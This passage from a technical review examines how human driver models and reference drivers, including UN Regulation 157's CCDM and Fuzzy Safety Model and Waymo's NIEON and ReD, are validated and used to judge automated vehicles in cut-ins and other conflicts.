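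Other learned models have passed simple behavioural checks but failed subtler ones. *Beyond RMSE* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) examined three models trained on Californian freeway data. All three reproduced how relative position and speed determine which car reaches a merging point first. They were less successful at predicting when drivers move over to let someone join the freeway, and they left too little room when changing lanes.

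### Why models fail to transfer

Dangerous events are rare in the data, so aggregate measures can hide a failure to predict them, as *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) points out. Rule-based traffic models leave out human lapses. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds a model of human error to its simulation and sets the error probabilities to match crash statistics from Michigan. This makes the simulated crash rate realistic for Michigan, but agreement with those statistics no longer tests the model. To test it, an analyst would have to compare the simulation with crashes from another state or from later years.

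**Small errors accumulate.** If a simulated car's acceleration is 0.2 m/s² too high, the car is 0.1 metres too far forward after one second and 6.4 metres after eight. By then it may be in a situation missing from the fitting data. One remedy, according to *Flow-ERD* (2026), is to penalise simulated drives that would be unlikely in the recorded data. Recordings made with a vehicle's own sensors also miss some of what the surrounding drivers are reacting to. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* attributes abnormal stops and traffic violations in closed-loop simulation to these gaps. Correcting for them reduced collisions by 31.2%.

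**Local norms differ.** Siebinga and colleagues left out lane changes to the right because German drivers have to return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the model's reward contains no such rule. But similarities between datasets only roughly follow national borders. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026), Westny, Axelsson and colleagues trained a predictor on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23. Three German motorway datasets resembled one another, but a Chinese one grouped with two from California. A learned measure of the distance between datasets had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the prediction errors, compared with 0.62 for differences in average speed. Analysts could use such a measure to anticipate where a model will fail before collecting a full test set.

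A model's score on the dataset it was fitted to is a poor guide to its performance on other datasets. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, compared three predictors that scored about equally on data from the dataset they were trained on. The predictor with the most built-in assumptions about how vehicles move transferred best in both directions between two large datasets. All three did poorly when trained on the larger dataset and tested on the smaller, so more training data did not guarantee better transfer.

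**Drivers change their behaviour around automated vehicles.** Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, extracted 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo vehicles and 3,172 ahead of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymo vehicles and 9.57 metres for the human-driven cars, and most of the difference remained among cut-ins at similar speeds. But only 9.1% of the gaps ahead of Waymo vehicles were below 5 metres, compared with 14.4% ahead of human-driven cars. A model fitted to cut-ins between human drivers would therefore predict too many gaps below 5 metres ahead of Waymo vehicles, and too few between 5 and 10 metres.

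The smaller median gap does not show that drivers take greater risks around Waymo vehicles. In 91.4% of the cut-ins ahead of a Waymo vehicle, the other car was travelling at least as fast, so the gap was not closing. Alhuraish and colleagues also acknowledge that a Waymo vehicle leaves more room ahead, which may encourage cut-ins. Whether drivers recognise the vehicle may matter too. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites a study in which drivers responded differently only when they could identify the vehicle by sight.

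Drivers' average behaviour can change without any driver adapting. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) separates adaptation from a change in which vehicles people follow. Suppose drivers always keep 2.0 seconds behind cars and 2.5 seconds behind automated trucks. If the share of time they spend behind the trucks rises from 10% to 50%, the average gap grows from 2.05 to 2.25 seconds. A model that takes the type of vehicle ahead as an input can handle this change without refitting, but it cannot handle real adaptation.

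### A test with three styles of automated driving

*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) studied adaptation directly. Fifty drivers from New York City met automated vehicles at a four-way intersection in a virtual-reality simulator. One style of vehicle always yielded, another never did, and a third imitated human decisions about when to yield.

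A response map predicts the driver's acceleration, on a scale from −1 to 1, as a weighted sum of both vehicles' positions over a three-second window. The window ends half a second before the prediction to allow for reaction time. Broaddus and colleagues fitted a separate map to each of 31 groups, defined by the scenario, the style of the automated vehicle and which vehicle entered the intersection first.

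The maps differed between the automated vehicle's driving styles. In one scenario, drivers braked for the vehicle that always yielded and for the one that imitated people, but they accelerated for the one that never yielded, because it would soon be out of the way. A model fitted to responses to either of the first two vehicles would have wrongly predicted braking for the third.

To check the maps, Broaddus and colleagues left out one trial at a time, fitted the map to the rest of the group and predicted the missing trial. The mean squared error was below 1 in every group, out of a possible 4. That is a weak result on its own, because a model that always predicted zero acceleration would also have an error of at most 1. Two groups from the same scenario had errors of 0.63 and 0.59, which means a typical error of almost 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Each map has about 240 weights, but these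 groups contained only three and six trials, fewer than the eight the study otherwise required.

Leaving out single trials tests whether a map works for another drive in the same scenario with the same style of vehicle, but not whether it would work at another intersection or with a new ADS. The trials were also grouped by which vehicle went first, which a simulation would have to predict. The maps were therefore tested only on the operational stage of the two-stage procedure, with the tactical outcome already given. A stronger test would be to fit a single model to two of the vehicle styles and use it to predict, for the third, both which vehicle goes first and how drivers respond.

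### What to do when the model fails

| Response | When it makes sense | Cost to the safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the domain of use | The failures share a recognisable feature, such as a short TTC | The developer needs other evidence for the excluded situations |
| Refit the model | The formula can represent the behaviour, but the data lacked it | The failed test data become fitting data, so analysts need a new test set |
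| Widen the uncertainty | The errors are moderate and follow no clear pattern | The comparison may become inconclusive or too lenient |
| Drop the model | It chooses the wrong manoeuvre even on its fitting data | Every conclusion that relied on it lapses |

Refitting is the most tempting choice and the easiest to misuse. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and analysts try 20 independent bad versions, each on a fresh sample, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Reusing the same test set makes it even easier for a bad model to pass, because analysts can adjust the model to the particular events in that set. Refitting can also make a model worse in situations it previously handled well. When Westny and colleagues retrained predictors on a new dataset, performance on the original one generally fell more when the two datasets had less in common. Analysts therefore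 have to repeat the old tests along with the new one.

Widening the uncertainty in a reference driver model can make the safety test less strict. In the cut-in, the final gap had a mean of 4.7 metres and a standard deviation of 3.7 metres, which implies a collision in about 10% of cases. Doubling the standard deviation raises that to 26%. An ADS that crashes in 20% of these cut-ins would therefore fail against the original reference driver but pass against the revised one. Analysts can avoid this by keeping doubt about the model separate from variation between drivers. They state a range for the reference driver's crash probability and require the ADS to have a crash probability below the lower end.

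### Whether a narrow domain is enough

Requiring driver models to work everywhere is arguably too strict, because no model would qualify. An ADS has a limited operational design domain, and its driver models need to be valid only there. Markkula and Dogar add that simple models may be adequate for ordinary car-following, because small differences in how a driver controls speed hardly affect the interaction. Some models also extend a little beyond their original site. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) reports that the prediction error of a lane-change model rose by 2% to 8% at a second site and by less than 10% in another city.

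No general model yet makes the limits unnecessary. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) tested OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as drivers in a simplified merge, without fitting them to driving data. Both reproduced some human responses to distance, but neither consistently reproduced the response to speed. Newer language models may do better, but they would have to pass the same tests.

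The argument for a narrow domain is sound for ordinary traffic but weaker for rare events, which also occur inside the operational design domain. Suppose a model is valid for cut-ins with a TTC above 3 seconds, which make up 99,900 of every 100,000 cut-ins. If the ADS collides in one in a million of these and in one in 20 of the remaining 100, the expected numbers of collisions are about 0.1 and 5. About 98% of the expected collisions are therefore in the 0.1% of cut-ins outside the model's valid range.

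The developer can still use the model within its limits, for example to compare braking strategies in everyday traffic. Near-crash recordings and test-track experiments can supply some of the missing evidence on the 100 severe cut-ins. The developer could also count all 100 as collisions, which gives a safe upper limit if the estimate of their frequency is right. However, that limit is 20 times the true figure and may be too high to support approval. Even in car-following, Markkula and Dogar warn that a simulated lead driver who never reacts late or brakes too hard can produce an ADS that is not defensive enough. They suggest it may be enough for the model to include these extremes, without representing every mental process behind them.

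The record of where a model may be used should give the type of road, the ranges of speed, gap and time to collision (TTC) covered by the tests, the countries and sites, what the model was used for, and whether the drivers were reacting to a human-driven or an automated vehicle. It should also list the failed tests and any refitting that followed. Simulation software can check these limits at every time step, since a closed-loop run that starts within them may drift outside. The assessor can then report how many of the simulated collisions occurred under conditions in which the model had never passed a test.

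## Comparing the vehicle with the reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 was the first international regulation for approving an ADS, and it contains two reference drivers. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on roads that have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. A person must remain available to take over. The original version, which took effect in January 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force from January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

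### Preventable and unpreventable crashes

The regulation forbids the ADS to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Annex 3 of the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives guidance on what counts as preventable, based on the simulated performance of a competent and careful human driver. If this reference driver avoids the collision in simulation, the scenario is preventable and the ADS must avoid it too. If the reference driver crashes, the scenario is unpreventable and the ADS is allowed to crash, although it must still minimise the risk to people. According to the annex, an ADS may be able to avoid some crashes that the reference driver cannot.

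The annex offers two reference drivers, the competent and careful driver model (CCDM) and the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), and applies both to three scenarios.

| Scenario | What happens | What starts the CCDM's response | What starts the FSM's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | A car from the next lane moves in ahead | The car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane | A lateral and a longitudinal check both indicate a risk |
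| Cut-out | The car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle | The car ahead strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre | The longitudinal check, but only once the car ahead has strayed that far |
| Deceleration | The car ahead brakes suddenly | The car ahead brakes harder than 5 m/s² | The longitudinal check |

Cut-ins also have a binding rule, separate from the two models. The ADS must avoid a collision with a slower car that cuts in at constant speed if

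TTC > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in m/s. The rule applies when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking, provided that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres.

### The competent and careful driver model

In a cut-in, the CCDM works as follows:

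1. The other car can wander up to 0.375 metres either side of the centre of its lane without causing a response.
2. Once it leaves this wandering zone, the model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. A further 0.75 seconds pass before braking can start.
4. The model brakes only if the TTC is below 2 seconds.
5. Its deceleration rises steadily to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds and stays there.

If the ego vehicle is closing on another car at 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres during the 1.15 seconds of perception and delay. It shrinks by another 5.54 metres while the braking builds up, and the closing speed falls to 7.72 m/s. Removing the remaining closing speed takes 7.72²/(2 × 7.59) = 3.93 metres. Avoiding a collision therefore requires a gap of about 21 metres in total, including about 9.5 metres once braking starts. If the gap is smaller than 21 metres when the other car leaves its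 wandering zone, the modelled driver crashes and the scenario counts as unpreventable.

In the earlier example, the human driver responded to a cut-in at 25 metres and finished 4.7 metres behind the other car. If the gap were 25 metres when the other car left its wandering zone, the CCDM would finish 4 metres behind, so its standard looks reasonable for this case. But the result depends heavily on the assumed delay, because each extra 0.1 seconds of delay moves the 21-metre line by 1 metre at this closing speed and by 2 metres at 20 m/s.

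The 2-second rule fails at high closing speeds. At a closing speed of 30 m/s, a 2-second gap is 60 metres, but the model needs 68 metres to brake. Above about 26 m/s (93 km/h), it crashes however far ahead the other car cuts in, because it always brakes too late. Closing speeds in a cut-in could not get that high under the original 60 km/h limit, but they can at 130 km/h, for example when a car pulls out of a slow queue at 30 km/h. The binding rule partly makes up for this, since at 30 m/s it still requires the ADS to avoid a collision if the TTC is above 2.85 seconds.

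### The Fuzzy Safety Model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed the FSM because the CCDM responds only to emergencies, whereas careful drivers often slow down gently before a cut-in. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) shows three motorway drivers doing so several seconds before the other car reached the lane marking. The FSM uses fuzzy logic to rate how unsafe a situation is on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the braking can match the danger.

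The lateral check finds a risk if the other car is ahead, slower and moving towards the ego vehicle's lane, and would reach the ego vehicle's path before the ego vehicle had passed it. The last condition is

lateral distance / lateral speed < (gap + length of both cars) / closing speed + 0.1 seconds.

The longitudinal check then calculates two metrics. The proactive metric (PFS) measures whether the ego vehicle could stop in time if the other car braked hard. With the ego vehicle at speed u and the other car at speed w, it uses two distances:

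d_safe = 0.75u + u²/(2 × 4) − w²/(2 × 7) + 2

d_unsafe = 0.75u + u²/(2 × 6) − w²/(2 × 7).

The 0.75 is the reaction time in seconds, 4 and 6 m/s² are the ego vehicle's comfortable and maximum braking, and 7 m/s² is the other car's maximum braking. The PFS is 0 if the gap minus a 2-metre margin is above d_safe, 1 if it is below d_unsafe, and changes linearly in between.

The critical metric (CFS) measures whether a collision is imminent if the other car keeps its present speed. For an ego vehicle that has not started to brake, the corresponding distances are

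d_safe = 0.75(u − w) + (u − w)²/(2 × 4)

d_unsafe = 0.75(u − w) + (u − w)²/(2 × 6).

The model brakes at 4 × PFS m/s² while the CFS is 0, and at 4 + 2 × CFS m/s², up to 6 m/s², once the CFS is positive. Braking starts after 0.75 seconds and builds up at the same rate as in the CCDM. The table gives each model's target deceleration at various gaps, with the ego vehicle at 30 m/s and the other car at 20 m/s.

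| Gap | TTC | PFS | CFS | FSM braking | CCDM braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 10 s | 0.26 | 0 | 1.1 m/s² | None |
| 80 m | 8 s | 0.77 | 0 | 3.1 m/s² | None |
| 25 m | 2.5 s | 1 | 0 | 4.0 m/s² | None |
| 18 m | 1.8 s | 1 | 0.48 | 5.0 m/s² | 7.6 m/s² |
| 15 m | 1.5 s | 1 | 1 | 6.0 m/s² | 7.6 m/s² |

The lateral check does little to prevent unnecessary braking at long distances. Suppose the other car is 80 metres ahead and 1.6 metres to the side, and both cars are 5 metres long. The ego vehicle would take 9 seconds to pass it, so any sideways drift faster than 0.18 m/s counts as a risk. The FSM's target deceleration would then be 3.1 m/s², even though the other car may only be wandering within its lane.

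### Replaying 38 near-crashes

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested the models on 38 cut-in near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study that recorded volunteers driving their own cars. They used video to reconstruct the path of the car cutting in, then ran each model through the events in counterfactual simulation. In simulations where the driver did not respond, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

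| Outcome | CCDM | FSM |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |

The CCDM braked late in 79% of the 34 events in which it responded, with a median delay of 0.5 seconds relative to the human driver. None of the four events without a response ended in a crash. The FSM braked early in 74% of its 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds, and in five events the lead was more than 2 seconds.

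Olleja and colleagues attribute the CCDM's crashes to its fixed timing. The model does not account for the other car's lateral speed, which was relatively high in all three crashes. In the 1.15 seconds before the model can brake, a car moving sideways at 0.5 m/s covers about 0.6 metres, but one moving at 2 m/s covers 2.3 metres and may already be largely in the ego vehicle's lane. Human drivers usually acted sooner, and 63% of them slowed down while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, whereas the CCDM did so in 35% of the events.

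The FSM predicts the other car's path but does not account for how soon the paths will cross. It therefore responds to small movements that a competent driver would ignore. In one event, it braked for a car two lanes away.

Some of the CCDM's half-second delay may come from how the study measured human responses. It counted a response as starting when the car's deceleration reached 0.2 m/s², which a driver can produce by lifting a foot off the accelerator. In their version of the CCDM, Mattas and colleagues assume that lifting off alone produces 0.4 m/s². If the human drivers lifted off before braking, the comparison exaggerates how late the CCDM braked and understates how early the FSM did, but this does not explain the three crashes.

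The choice of events could bias the results in either direction. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, compared with about a third of US licence holders, and younger drivers tend to detect hazards more slowly. A more experienced group might have made the CCDM look even later by comparison. However, the SHRP2 researchers found events by looking for sudden manoeuvres such as hard braking, which could miss drivers who never reacted, and the study left out events involving distraction. Both choices favour safer drivers, although excluding distraction is reasonable when the standard is a competent and careful driver. The study also excluded drivers who steered out of danger, because the models can only brake.

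The human drivers avoided every crash because the study included only near-crashes. The sample is also small, so the CCDM's three crashes in the 24 events that needed a response are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 32%. The study shows that the CCDM can crash in situations that ordinary drivers handled safely, but not how often it would do so on the road.

### What the developers found in everyday traffic

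Mattas and colleagues had already compared the models on the German highD motorway recordings. They selected 99 severe cut-ins, in which the TTC fell to 5 seconds or less at some point, and 243,897 pairs of cars that stayed in adjacent lanes. The human drivers avoided a collision every time, so a good model should classify every cut-in as preventable. It should also seldom brake for a car that stays in its lane. The comparison included Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a framework from Mobileye that requires hard braking when both the lateral and longitudinal distances become unsafe.

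| Model | Cut-ins wrongly labelled unpreventable | Adjacent pairs in which the model braked |
|---|---|---|
| Binding cut-in rule, as a driver model | 14 | 0 |
| CCDM | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| FSM | 0 | 15,782 |

The results agree with those from the near-crashes. The CCDM crashed in 9% of the severe cut-ins, although none of the human drivers in those events braked harder than 3 m/s². The FSM avoided every collision but braked in 6.5% of the adjacent pairs, where no one changed lanes. Mattas and colleagues defend this braking, saying that it was usually gentle and that the FSM braked hard less often than the human drivers did. Human drivers slowed down at some point in 78% of the pairs, but the recordings do not show how often the car in the next lane was the reason.

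The versions they tested differ from those in the current regulation. They set the FSM's comfortable braking at 3 m/s² instead of 4. At the speeds in the earlier table, this makes it respond to cars up to 148 metres ahead instead of 110, so the regulation's version would probably brake for fewer adjacent cars. They also made the CCDM wait until the other car had moved 0.72 metres beyond its wandering zone, whereas the current text specifies a 0.4-second wait. For a car moving sideways at 1 m/s, the distance threshold adds about 0.3 seconds to the delay, which may account for some of the nine failures.

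### Why both errors matter for approval

The CCDM brakes late, which makes its standard too lenient. In the 10 m/s cut-in, it can avoid a collision only if the other car cuts in at least 21 metres ahead. If competent drivers respond half a second sooner, they can avoid a collision at 16 metres. An ADS could then hit a car that cuts in at 18 metres and still pass, although a competent driver would have avoided it.

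A reference driver that brakes too early can make the test too strict. Olleja and colleagues describe a car that drifts slightly towards the lane marking and then, a second or two later, suddenly cuts in. The FSM may already have slowed down because of the drift. One second of braking at 4 m/s² reduces a closing speed of 10 m/s to 6 m/s, which shortens the distance needed to bring it to zero at 6 m/s² from 8.3 metres to 3. A careful human driver who reasonably ignored the drift might be unable to avoid the crash, but the FSM would classify it as preventable and the ADS would fail.

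An ADS designed to respond whenever the FSM does could also be overcautious. But the regulation does not require this design, and Mattas and colleagues stress that developers can use any control strategy that is at least as safe as the reference. A faster reaction or a steering manoeuvre could make up for not braking early.

The evidence against the CCDM is more direct, because it crashed in events where real drivers did not, both in the near-crashes and in everyday traffic. The FSM's early braking suggests that its standard is too strict, but neither dataset can confirm this because neither includes a crash that a competent driver failed to avoid. For this reason, Olleja and colleagues recommend testing reference drivers on real crashes as well as near-crashes. For now, the two models can give different results for the same cut-in, and Annex 3 has no rule for deciding between them.

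### The case for simple published models

Despite these faults, a simple published model gives developers a clear design target, and approval authorities can check the result with a short simulation. The Joint Research Centre has published the FSM's code, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Mattas and colleagues point out that a regulator could instead set an overall target for crashes or deaths, but developers would find it very hard to prove that they had met it.

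Authorities can also apply the model to scenarios that the developer has not seen, which makes it harder to design an ADS around a fixed list of tests. The FSM's metrics help authorities choose difficult scenarios. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) similarly uses the model to judge how much difficulty an assisted lane change causes for the car behind.

Different groups can implement the same published model differently. Olleja and colleagues note that the regulation does not specify exactly how to calculate the CCDM's TTC. Mattas and colleagues use a fixed perception distance, which can move the boundary between preventable and unpreventable collisions by several metres. At a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s, a car takes 1.44 seconds to cover that distance of 0.72 metres, about a second longer than the 0.4 seconds in the regulation's current text. In a cut-in at a closing speed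 of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by about 10 metres in that extra second. Published code and a set of standard test results would help to expose such discrepancies.

Fixed parameters also do not represent the differences between drivers. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) draws the reaction time from a log-normal distribution with a mean of 0.92 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.28 seconds. Suppose the reaction time starts when the other car leaves its wandering zone, and drivers brake at a full 6 m/s² as soon as it ends. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, 52% would crash with a gap of 17 metres, 11% with 21 metres and 2% with 25 metres. The regulator would still have to decide what share of drivers must avoid a crash before it counts as preventable, but that decision would be explicit instead of implicit in the chosen delay.

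### Revisions since 2023

The amendments that raised the speed limit also added the FSM to the regulation. The Joint Research Centre presented the model to the drafting group in June 2021. In July 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs' record of the drafting documents, *UN Regulation No. 157*, two industry associations submitted a paper titled "Concerns with proposed ALKS performance model". The group kept the CCDM and included the FSM as an alternative.

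Later amendments do not appear to have changed either model. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* describes four supplements from 2023 to 2025, which deal with matters such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and the roads on which lane changes are allowed. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still uses the FSM with the parameters from the 2023 text. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane keeping systems approved under the new general ADS regulation, UN Regulation 185. Another set of changes, due for a vote in March 2027, concerns systems that drivers can activate in several countries. None of these summaries mentions Olleja and colleagues' suggestion to make the reference driver's response depend on the urgency of the situation, for example through the other car's sideways speed.

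## Comparing the vehicle with reference drivers based on human response timing

Both reference drivers in UN Regulation 157 wait a fixed time before braking, however fast the danger develops. People respond sooner when a conflict escalates quickly than when it builds up slowly. Waymo has developed two reference drivers that reproduce this pattern. NIEON estimates when an attentive person would respond, and the newer ReD also simulates how that person chooses between braking and steering.

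### Starting the clock at the moment of surprise

Measuring a response time requires a starting point, which is seldom clear in ordinary traffic. In a laboratory experiment, timing starts when a signal appears. When a car drifts out of the next lane, timing could start at the car's first sideways movement, when it reaches the lane marking, or somewhere in between. Engström, Liu and colleagues argue in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* that response times from controlled experiments transfer poorly to real conflicts for this reason, and because human responses depend so much on the situation.

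The method measures response time from the moment the scene begins to contradict the driver's expectations. A driver with a green light expects a car on the side road to stop, so its approach is surprising only when it fails to slow down. The evidence that it won't stop grows the longer it goes without braking. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) models the driver as gradually accumulating such evidence until they act.

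NIEON stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain that the model comes from recordings of people who were looking at the road when a conflict began. The time between the start and end of the surprising evidence is the ramp-up time, and the model makes the response time a linear function of it:

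response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time.

With an invented intercept of 0.5 seconds and a slope of 0.8, the reference driver responds after 0.7 seconds to a child running into the road, if the ramp-up time is 0.25 seconds. The driver responds after 2.1 seconds to a car that drifts across the lane marking over 2 seconds. The longer delay does not necessarily make the test easier, because a slow drift also leaves more time to avoid a collision.

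The response time determines only when NIEON acts, so Waymo simulates three manoeuvres (braking, swerving left and swerving right) and keeps the one with the best outcome. A real driver has to choose a manoeuvre without knowing how the event will end, which makes NIEON a stricter benchmark than a real driver in this respect. NIEON is also always attentive, and Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no human driver performs at this level all the time, since everyone looks away from the road now and then.

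### NIEON as a pass mark

Waymo uses NIEON in its collision avoidance testing, one of several checks that an ADS must pass before driverless service begins in a new area. The tests cover conflicts that another road user starts, such as a driver running a red light. Engineers take scenarios from crash databases, naturalistic recordings and Waymo's own driving, and create others by systematically combining road layouts with manoeuvres. They stage most of the scenarios on a test track and feed the recorded sensor data to each new version of the software in simulation. Sometimes they first change the other vehicles' speeds or positions to make the conflict more urgent.

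For San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo started with scenarios from its older service in the Phoenix suburbs and looked for gaps. Its vehicles had met eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the denser areas. The engineers added scenarios with people breaking away from a crowd, scooter riders suddenly leaving a crossing, and pedestrians stepping out from behind double-parked vehicles.

The ADS must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON. A collision counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated probability of a serious injury is at least 5% for a collision between vehicles, 1.5% for a child pedestrian, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The requirement applies to each group of similar conflicts, to all conflicts with vehicles combined, and to all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists combined.

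Grouping conflicts by type prevents a good result in one type from hiding a bad result in another. Suppose NIEON hits 20 pedestrians and 10 crossing vehicles in a test set, and the ADS hits 15 pedestrians and 14 crossing vehicles. The ADS has fewer collisions in total (29 versus 30) but fails because it hits more crossing vehicles.

Waymo can make the standard stricter by lowering the intercept, which Kusano and colleagues compare to choosing a higher percentile of human drivers. Waymo uses a lower intercept for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles. At 30 mph, lowering the intercept by 0.2 seconds gives NIEON another 2.7 metres to brake, which can determine whether it hits a pedestrian. A statement that the ADS matches an attentive human therefore means little unless it specifies the intercept.

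The choice of scenarios also affects the result. Waymo concentrates on conflicts that NIEON avoids only some of the time, because a conflict that every driver or no driver can avoid doesn't separate good performance from bad. Engineers vary NIEON's response time in steps and add scenarios to any group in which the collision rate does not change significantly. They don't weight the scenarios by how often they occur on the road, so the results cannot be turned into a crash rate.

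Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track. This criterion is cautious, but the track tests use soft targets such as pedestrian and cyclist dummies, so they do not directly check simulated conflicts between two cars. The method also ignores what happens after the original conflict, such as a third vehicle hitting the ADS vehicle after it swerves around a car.

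### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

A developer that designs the test set for its own vehicle can be suspected of favouring the vehicle, but less so if the tests are based on real crashes. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) ran Waymo's ADS and the NIEON reference driver through counterfactual simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes. All four authors work for Waymo, which also built the reference driver and the simulator.

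The crashes happened over ten years in the part of Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo later ran a driverless service. Waymo's researchers put the ADS in the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's sudden action, and left out vehicles struck from behind. They included only cases where a conflict still occurred with the ADS driving, since otherwise neither driver would have anything to avoid. Sixteen conflicts met these conditions.

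| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo's ADS | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Collisions remaining | 4 | 6 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

NIEON reduced the severity of five of the six collisions it did not avoid. The remaining injury risk was 7% of the original with the ADS and 16% with NIEON.

Scanlon and colleagues report that the ADS had a lower injury risk than NIEON in every event. This cannot be true of the crashes that both prevented, since the risk was then zero for both. But if the ADS never did worse, it must have prevented the same ten crashes as NIEON plus two more, and had milder collisions in the other four. Six differences in the same direction are unlikely to be luck, since the chance of six heads in six coin tosses is 1 in 64. The size of the advantage is much less certain, because the difference in prevented crashes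 comes from two events in one suburb.

The 84% also shows how much an attentive driver could have achieved. Kusano and colleagues cited it in 2022 as evidence that NIEON is a demanding benchmark. However, part of the reduction may come from the ADS's driving. Before the conflict, NIEON behaves exactly as the ADS did, including its speed and position, so if the ADS approached more slowly than the original driver, NIEON did too.

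This design isolates the last few seconds, so it compares reactions fairly. But it doesn't credit the ADS for conflicts that its earlier driving prevented, or penalize it for approaching a hazard too fast.

### How ReD simulates a driver

ReD (Reference Driver) simulates the whole process from seeing a hazard to moving the pedals. Schumann, Engström and colleagues described it in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (*Nature Communications*, June 2026). Four of the seven authors work at Waymo and three at Delft University of Technology. ReD is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep their experience close to what they expect and prefer. A driver expects and prefers to stay in lane, keep up speed and avoid collisions.

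The model goes through the same steps every 0.2 seconds. It begins with perception. People don't see distances and speeds directly, so the model works from the angle that the other vehicle takes up in the driver's view and from the rate at which this angle grows, which psychologists call looming. For a vehicle of width w at distance d, closing at speed Δv,

angle ≈ w/d and looming ≈ wΔv/d².

The modelled driver cannot detect looming below 0.00215 radians per second. If the car ahead is 1.72 metres wide, the driver can notice a closing speed of 2 m/s only within 40 metres, and one of 10 m/s only within about 89 metres. A driver who is far behind therefore notices braking late.

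The model then predicts what the other vehicle will do by simulating 75 versions of the next 6 seconds, with random variation in that vehicle's steering and acceleration. It gives more weight to futures in which the other driver obeys the rules, for example by staying in lane or giving way. Without this bias, it would react to harmless cars in the next lane because any of them could swerve. Once a vehicle breaks a rule, the bias fades and the model allows for any physically possible path.

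The model then checks whether its current plan still makes sense. Every predicted outcome gets a score, with large penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and smaller ones for crossing a lane marking, losing speed or braking hard. The surprise ε_t is the difference between the best possible score and the one expected under the current plan. The model adds it up over time:

E_t = E_(t−1) + λε_t,

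where λ sets how fast surprise builds up. While E_t is below 1, the driver keeps to the plan and merely extends it by one step. When E_t reaches 1, the driver makes a new plan. If a slowly developing conflict adds 0.1 per step, this takes ten steps, or 2 seconds. If an urgent one adds 0.25, it takes four steps, or 0.8 seconds. The dependence on urgency that NIEON represents with a straight line thus follows from the accumulation itself.

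To find a new plan, the model tries 100 combinations of braking, accelerating and steering, keeps the best ten, and samples another 100 around them. After ten rounds it takes the best plan found. The search is deliberately limited because people under time pressure do not consider every option either. As a result, the model can miss an available escape route.

Finally, a driver who moves a foot from the accelerator to the brake presses neither pedal for 0.2 seconds. In one simulated run, the car ahead braked suddenly while the modelled driver followed 1.5 seconds behind at 15 m/s. The driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to change pedals, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds.

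### Three tests against human drivers

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in three kinds of conflict. They adjusted 13 parameters by hand until the model's behaviour resembled people's in the first two, then used the same values for the third.

| Conflict | Simulated runs | Human data | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard | 896 | Trends from earlier studies | Collisions at a gap of half a second, where no human data exist |
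| Oncoming car enters the lane | 64 at each of three angles | 21 or 22 people per angle | Steers at least half a second late at the shallowest angle |
| Car turns into the lane without giving way | 96 in each of two variants | 26 people per variant | Slightly too few collisions when the car does not stop first |

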